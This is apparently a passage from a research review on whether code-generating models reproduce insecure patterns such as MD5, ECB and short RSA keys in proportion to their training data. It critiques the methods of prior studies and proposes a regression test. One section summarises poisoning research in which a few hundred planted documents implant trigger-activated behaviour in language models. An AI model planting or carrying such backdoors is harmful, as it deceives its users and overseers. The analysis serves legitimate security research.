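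The gap between 5.8% and 81% doesn't measure amplification, because the two rates have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of all training examples, most of which have nothing to do with the weakness, while the 81% is a share of answers to descriptions from the affected group. The comparable training figure is the share of vulnerable solutions within that group. If the test descriptions came from the same 255, about 75 descriptions involving unchecked input remained for training, and 40 in each of the other groups. With 40 vulnerable examples, that share would be about 53% for unchecked input and 100% for the other two.

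The table shows this comparison for the experiments with 20 vulnerable examples, which made up 2.9% of the training data. CodeT5+ and CodeBERT had already been trained on public code, while Seq2Seq was trained from scratch.

| Type of weakness | Estimated corpus share | CodeT5+ | CodeBERT | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 27% | 41% | 12% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration | 50% | 36% | 27% | 9% |
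| Poor data protection | 50% | 33% | 33% | 6% |

Only one of the nine output shares is above the estimated corpus share. This is at best a rough test, because each group combines several weaknesses and a single answer changes the result by 3 points. The models also wrote a lot of incorrect code, which lowers the output share when it contains neither the vulnerable nor the safe pattern. Seq2Seq had by far the lowest correctness scores, which may be why it wrote so few vulnerabilities.

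The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a larger share of vulnerable code in the training data leads to more vulnerable output, because the descriptions and the size of the dataset stayed the same. It gives little support to the claim that models greatly amplify patterns in their training data.

### Cryptographic call sequences from GitHub

An experiment with Java's cryptographic APIs could have tested the hypothesis on the tasks where people most often cite it. In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) collected 213 sequences of API calls from 42 GitHub projects, each with a description of what the code does. Of the 206 sequences they could check against rules for correct use, 123 (59.7%) contained at least one misuse. They also wrote corrected versions of all 206.

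The study started with DeepAPI, an older neural network that turns a description into a sequence of Java calls. It had learned from about 7.5 million sequences, but very few used cryptography, and its vocabulary contained only the 10,000 most common words. Of the 219 different words in the cryptographic sequences, 94 were too rare to be included, so the model could not write calls that needed them. Current models build names from smaller tokens, so they don't have this limitation.

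The researchers trained DeepAPI further on the 213 sequences and also trained a new model on those sequences alone. They tested both on examples left out of training, using BLEU, which measures how closely one sequence matches another. The new model's output matched the original GitHub sequences, which contained misuse, slightly better than the corrected ones (37.6% against 31.9%), as one would expect if it had learned from the originals.

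BLEU doesn't measure how often the model repeated a misuse. A missing call that makes a program insecure may lower the score less than a harmless difference does. Tony and colleagues did not count misuses in the output because the output differed too much from the correct sequences for a count to be meaningful. They also used the corrected sequences only for scoring and did not train another model on them, so the study does not compare training on flawed data with training on corrected data.

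### When the number of examples matters more than their share

In poisoning experiments, where researchers plant documents in the training data, the number of planted documents matters more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents had similar effects on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

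The planted behavior appears only after a particular trigger phrase. The trigger is almost absent from the rest of the corpus, so nearly every example of what follows it comes from the planted documents, even if more ordinary text is added. By contrast, an insecure usage pattern is one of several ways of doing the same task that appear in the corpus. If a corpus has 250 examples of ECB and 10,000 of GCM for the same kind of request, ECB makes up 2.4% of those examples. With 20 times as many GCM examples, its share falls to about 0.1%, and a model that has learned the new proportions will rarely write it.

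## Separating frequency from task complexity and API popularity

The retraining experiments come closest to isolating the effect of training data, but they used small models and combined many kinds of tasks. Most other studies had no access to the training data. The table compares what the main studies counted and held constant, which determines which version of the hypothesis each could test.

| Study | Counted in the corpus | Counted in the output | Model's own training data visible? | Held fixed | Claim tested |
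|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, encryption with Codex | Nothing | Programs with short RSA keys or ECB | Only to OpenAI | Prompts, while model size varied | None directly |
| Pearce and colleagues, Copilot | Nothing | Distinct valid programs with a given weakness | No | Model, while one prompt varied | None directly |
| Jesse and colleagues, old Java bugs | Nothing | Completions identical to the bug or the fix | No | Code before the faulty statement | Repetition of individual bugs |
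| Mousavi and colleagues, Java security APIs | Insecure uses on GitHub, from another study | Programs with at least one misuse | No | Nothing | Proportional reproduction, on average |
| Wang and colleagues, deprecated functions | Old and new calls in public code | Old calls among completions that used either | No | The job, which is often the same for both functions | Proportional reproduction |
| Jain and colleagues, cloud APIs | Occurrences of each API's name | Valid calls | For StarCoder2 only | Number of required arguments, roughly | Popular APIs are called correctly |
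| Twist and colleagues, libraries | Nothing | Libraries in repeated answers | No | The request | Amplification |
| Improta and colleagues, cleaned data | Functions flagged by Semgrep | Functions flagged by Semgrep | Fine-tuning data only | Starting model and tasks | Flawed examples cause flawed output |
| Cotroneo and colleagues, added vulnerabilities | Vulnerable examples | Vulnerable answers | All of it for one model, fine-tuning data for two | Descriptions and size of the dataset | More vulnerable examples cause more vulnerable output |

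Only Jain and colleagues counted anything in a large model's pretraining data, and they counted API names regardless of how each call used the API. Researchers who compared competing usage patterns used other public code as a stand-in for the training data. None of these studies measured both the share of code for a task that uses a given pattern in a model's full training corpus and the share of the model's answers to the same task that use it. Models and programmers may therefore make similar mistakes for reasons other than how often a pattern appears in the training data.

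### Complex tasks can mislead programmers and models alike

A task with many steps and parameters can lead both programmers and models to make mistakes, as can an API that is easy to misuse. The misuse rates of programmers and models will then be correlated across tasks, even if the model has copied nothing.

In an invented example, four tasks require one, two, four and eight security decisions, such as choosing a key length or generating a salt. Programmers get each decision wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A researcher removes every insecure program from the corpus and trains a model on the rest. This model has never seen a misuse, but it is unreliable and also gets each decision wrong 20% of the time. A program is secure only if all its decisions are right, so the misuse rate for k decisions is

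1 − 0.8ᵏ

The last column shows a better model, trained on the same clean data, that gets each decision wrong only 10% of the time.

| Security decisions | Programmers' misuse rate | Model with 20% errors | Model with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 34% |
| 8 | 83% | 83% | 57% |

The less reliable model matches the programmers on every task, so the correlation is exactly 1. A researcher who compared this model with ordinary public code would conclude that it reproduces misuse in perfect proportion. The better model's correlation is still 0.99.

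Frequency and complexity are hard to separate in the GPT-4 results. Mousavi and colleagues report that 91% of the answers to the JCA tasks contained a valid program, compared with 76% for JSSE, 34% for Biometrics, 32% for OAuth and 26% for Play Integrity. Frequency could explain this order, because JCA and JSSE are probably far more common in public code than the three Google APIs. Complexity could explain much the same order, because JCA and JSSE are built into Java, whereas the Google APIs need external libraries, and many of the invalid programs failed because of missing or wrong imports.

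The researchers also found 20 types of misuse in GPT-4's code, all of them common in real software. This is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds, because they used a list of misuse types from earlier papers about programmers' mistakes to search the programs that used Google APIs. They could easily have missed a mistake that only models make.

The specific mistake a model makes can be more informative than its misuse rate. Some of GPT-4's programs created RSA keys of 512 or 1,024 bits instead of the recommended 2,048. Writing 512 is about as easy as writing 2,048, so complexity doesn't explain the choice. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the model learned these lengths from old code, written when they were considered secure. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how common they were in the training data. The same reasoning doesn't apply to ECB in Java, which is the default when the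 code doesn't specify a mode.

Task complexity can't explain all insecure output. When Improta and colleagues removed the flagged functions from the fine-tuning data, the model's code had 45% fewer security issues on the same tasks.

Results from a single model can also vary greatly with the tasks. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, all now old, on three sets of Python tasks, each task designed around a particular weakness. StarCoder2 wrote code with the intended weakness in 4.0% of the tasks in one set, SecCodePLT, and 24.0% in another, SecurityEval, although its training data was the same. SecurityEval covers more types of weakness, so its tasks may involve patterns that are insecure more often in the corpus, or they may be harder, and the overall rates are consistent with either explanation.

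### Popular APIs have more examples of every pattern

Suppose two APIs are each misused in 60% of their occurrences in the training data. The first occurs 100,000 times, giving the model 60,000 insecure examples and 40,000 secure ones. The second occurs 500 times, giving it 300 insecure examples and 200 secure ones. A researcher who counted only the insecure examples would rate the first API as 200 times more dangerous, although the misuse rates are identical. If the model then used the first API more securely because it had learned it better, having more insecure examples would seem to make models safer.

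Popularity can also affect the proportions themselves. A widely used API tends to have better documentation, more tutorials and more public warnings about its pitfalls. These help programmers avoid misuse, which lowers the share of misuse in the corpus. The model also learns from them which pattern is safe. Misuse would then have a low share in both the corpus and the model's output, even if the model learned only from the warnings and not from how often programmers use each pattern.

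Counting how often a pattern appears in code misses written warnings against it. A model may have been trained on many programs that use MD5 and many articles that advise against it, and GPT-4 sometimes wrote MD5 code while recommending SHA-256 in the text. *Bridging Generation and Training* also notes that differences in popularity go along with differences in complexity and documentation.

The two confounds are correlated, because programmers often prefer libraries that are easy to use. A study that compares a popular, simple API with a rare, complicated one can't determine whether popularity or simplicity caused the result.

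### Errors in the counts

The corpus share can be hard to establish even with access to the training data, because public code contains many forks (copies of whole projects) and copies of individual files. Suppose the corpus has 900 copies of one file that uses MD5, and 100 unrelated files that use SHA-256. MD5 has a share of 90% if every copy counts, but about 1% if each distinct file counts once. The relevant figure depends on how the model's developers removed duplicates before training.

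Old versions of files cause a similar problem. According to *Bridging Generation and Training*, an audit of pretraining data by Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 file versions with a known vulnerability that a newer version fixes. A count from today's GitHub would include mostly the fixed versions of these files, but the model learned from the vulnerable ones.

Developers also decide how heavily to weight each source, and they may repeat a small, high-quality collection several times. Suppose a corpus has equally many encryption examples from GitHub and from tutorials, and 80% of the GitHub examples use ECB but only 20% of the tutorials do. ECB's overall share is 50%. If the model sees each tutorial four times for every time it sees a GitHub file, the effective share is

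(1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / (1 + 4) = 32%

A model that wrote ECB 32% of the time would exactly match the frequency in its training data, but it would seem safer than its corpus to anyone who didn't know how the corpus was weighted.

Static analysers also introduce errors. If the true corpus share of misuse is 64% and an analyser finds only 49% of the cases, as CryptoGuard did in one benchmark, the measured share is about 31%. If careful reviewers then found misuse in 64% of the model's output, the model's misuse rate would appear to be double the corpus rate, even though the two are equal.

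Using the same analyser for the corpus and the output makes the figures more comparable, but the analyser can miss the same flaws in both, as Semgrep could in the cleaning experiment. Even good detectors miss some flaws. *Bridging Generation and Training* cites the detector built for CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta. In a manual check, 96% of the detector's warnings were correct, but it missed 21% of the insecure patterns that its rules covered.

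### The CWE Top 25 is not a count of code

Some researchers use a ranking of weaknesses in place of a count. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and publishes an annual list of the 25 most dangerous. Yan and colleagues listed the ten weaknesses that each of eight models produced most often on the 1,071 SecCodePLT tasks. Together the lists contained only 11 different weaknesses, 6 of which were not in the 2024 Top 25. The researchers concluded that the models are "equally inclined" to write common and less common vulnerabilities.

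This would count against the frequency hypothesis only if the Top 25 measured how common each weakness is in training data. MITRE bases the ranking on how often a weakness causes publicly reported vulnerabilities and how severe those are. A weakness that is very common in hobby projects can therefore rank low, because nobody examines those projects for vulnerabilities. The list also covers all programming languages, while the models had to write Python. Writing outside the bounds of a block of memory ranks near the top because of languages such as C, but it hardly ever happens in ordinary Python code.

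The comparison also counts types of weakness, not how often the models produced them. The five types on MITRE's list could account for most of the vulnerable programs, or for very few. SecCodePLT's tasks in this experiment targeted 21 weaknesses, 10 of which were on the 2024 list, so even a model with no preference would be expected to split its most frequent weaknesses about evenly between those on the list and those off it.

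The benchmark also had more tasks for some weaknesses than others, such as 70 for path traversal and 51 for cross-site scripting. All the tasks for a given weakness were variations on five original problems. A weakness could therefore reach a model's top ten because the benchmark tested it more often. The benchmark may also explain why the models' lists were similar. Yan and colleagues suggest that the cause is similar architectures or training data, but all eight models were given the same tasks, and a task that leads one model to write insecure code may well do the same with another.

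### Ten papers out of 114

*Bridging Generation and Training* covers 114 papers published between 2021 and early 2026. Ten of them link vulnerable training examples to insecure generated code, but they use very different kinds of evidence. Asare and colleagues compared how often Copilot repeated old bugs with how often it wrote the fixes. Jahanshahi and Mockus found vulnerable files in pretraining data, which shows that models could have learned from them. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues planted malicious hardware designs in a training set and got a model to reproduce them in response to a trigger.

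The ten also include two user studies of people programming with AI assistants, and the original Codex and Copilot studies, neither of which reported how common any insecure pattern was in the training data. The review counted any paper that reported, analysed or explicitly discussed such a link, so the total reflects how much attention the idea has received, not how many experiments have confirmed it.

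The count of ten papers also leaves out a relevant experiment by Improta and colleagues, because the review uses it as evidence about invalid Python. The experiment also measured security issues, and it is arguably better evidence than most of the papers on the list.

The review found more papers on gaps and imbalances in training data, with 22 linking poor coverage of a topic, language or API to lower-quality output and 17 linking quality to how common something is or to the mixture of data. In one of the 22, Liang and colleagues found that models solved 56.1% of tasks involving Rust APIs from before their training cutoff, but only 32.5% of those involving newer ones. This fits the popularity claim but doesn't show what share of a model's output uses a given pattern.

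### A more direct test

A better test would start with a model whose training data is public, such as StarCoder2. It would use pairs of patterns that differ in a single choice, as in these two lines of Python:

```python
hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest()
hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()
```

Both lines use the same library, and as in GPT-4's hashing tasks, neither option is a default or takes more code. Java has similar pairs, such as `HmacMD5` and `HmacSHA256` for message authentication codes, or RSA keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits. Within such a pair, differences in complexity or library popularity can't explain why a model prefers one option. ECB and GCM would be a less suitable pair because GCM needs extra code for the IV.

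The researchers would have to count both options separately for each task. MD5 may be common for naming cached files and rare for checking downloads, so a single overall share would be wrong for both tasks. They would also have to treat duplicates and repeated sources as the training process did, and check a sample of the counts by hand.

They would then write new prompts for each task and measure how likely the model is to choose each option. The prompts shouldn't contain other code that reveals which option comes next, because surrounding code can strongly affect the choice. Reading the probabilities directly from the model is better than sampling a few answers, because even if the insecure option never appears in 30 answers, its true share could be as high as about 10%.

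Let c be the corpus share of the insecure option and o its output share. The regression would be

log[o / (1 − o)] = a + b × log[c / (1 − c)] + d × (API popularity) + e × (complexity) + (task effect)

The expressions in square brackets are odds, so the regression relates the log-odds in the output to the log-odds in the corpus. The controls for popularity, complexity and task account for differences *between* pairs. For example, models may generally write insecure options more often among rarely used APIs. Testing the same choice in several programming languages could provide an estimate of the task effect. If MD5 is more common for checking downloads in PHP than in Go, its corpus share differs between the two languages while the task stays the same.

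The slope b is the main result. The table shows the output share b would imply for three corpus shares, assuming a is zero and the controls have no effect.

| Slope b | Corpus share 20% | Corpus share 50% | Corpus share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 6% | 50% | 94% |

A slope of 0 means that the corpus share has no effect on what the model writes. A slope between 0 and 1 means that frequency has an effect, but the model's choices are more evenly split than the corpus. A slope of 1 means that the model uses each option in proportion to its frequency in the corpus. A slope above 1 means that the model amplifies the difference, using the more common option even more often than its corpus share would predict.

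These interpretations also depend on a, which measures a general preference for or against the insecure option. Suppose the slope is 1 but instruction tuning has made the model less likely to write insecure code, so that a = −1. An insecure pattern with a corpus share of 64% would then have an output share of about 40%. Frequency would still predict differences between patterns very well, but each insecure pattern would have a smaller share of the output than of the corpus.

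Temperature also changes the slope, because it multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned the corpus shares perfectly would have a slope of 2, so the test should use a temperature of 1. Random errors in the corpus counts lower the slope. If they make up 30% of the variation in the measured log-odds, a true slope of 1 will appear as about 0.7, even without the other controls. A slope slightly below 1 would therefore be weak evidence against proportional reproduction.

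The number of pairs matters more than the number of answers to each prompt. As a rough guide, suppose the corpus log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the results scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the slope is then about

1 / (1.5 × √n)

for n independent pairs. With 10 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ±0.4, too wide to distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 1.3. With 50 pairs it is about ±0.2, and with 100 about ±0.13. The controls would make these margins somewhat wider.

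Even this regression would be observational. Patterns that are common in code may also be common in advice, or some unmeasured property may make both programmers and models more likely to use them. A firmer test would be to train copies of one model on data that differ only in whether MD5 has a share of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% for the same task. Such control is feasible for at least some models. *Bridging Generation and Training* describes an experiment by Fujii and colleagues that removed code that didn't compile while keeping the architecture, the amount of training and the other data the same.

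### Similar tests with ordinary language

Nobody seems to have published this regression for API usage patterns. The closest tests are on ordinary language, and each includes some of the parts the regression needs.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares the frequency of 24 features of prose in human text and in model output. For models with public training data, it uses 100,000 documents from that data or a similar sample, then divides each feature's frequency in 1,000 outputs by its frequency in the documents. It treats a difference of more than 10% as significant. But the outputs were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which can cause a much larger difference by itself. For example, if a feature depended on a single choice between two options and the model had learned its 1% frequency perfectly, sampling at 0.7 would reduce that frequency to about 0.14%. The prompts also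 cover various topics instead of matching the contexts in the documents.

*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much more probable a verb is after a subject that agrees with it than after one that doesn't. It then uses regression to relate this to how often the verb and both subjects occur in the model's training data. In German, word frequency had more influence on models trained on speech to children than on models trained on Wikipedia. However, the regression uses the frequency of each word, so it tests popularity. The test for code would need the relative frequency of two competing options.

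*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) does compare competing options, in this case two orders of the same adjectives, such as "big red car" and "red big car". It counts both orders in the Pile, a public training corpus, and calculates

log(count of one order) − log(count of the other)

This equals the log-odds of the corpus share. The study then correlates such differences with the model's preference at several points during training, using only the text the model has seen so far. In a larger model, seeing an order once was enough to strengthen the preference for it. Because the correlation uses ranks, it can show that the model tends to prefer the more common order, but not by how much. Slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2 would all give a perfect rank correlation.
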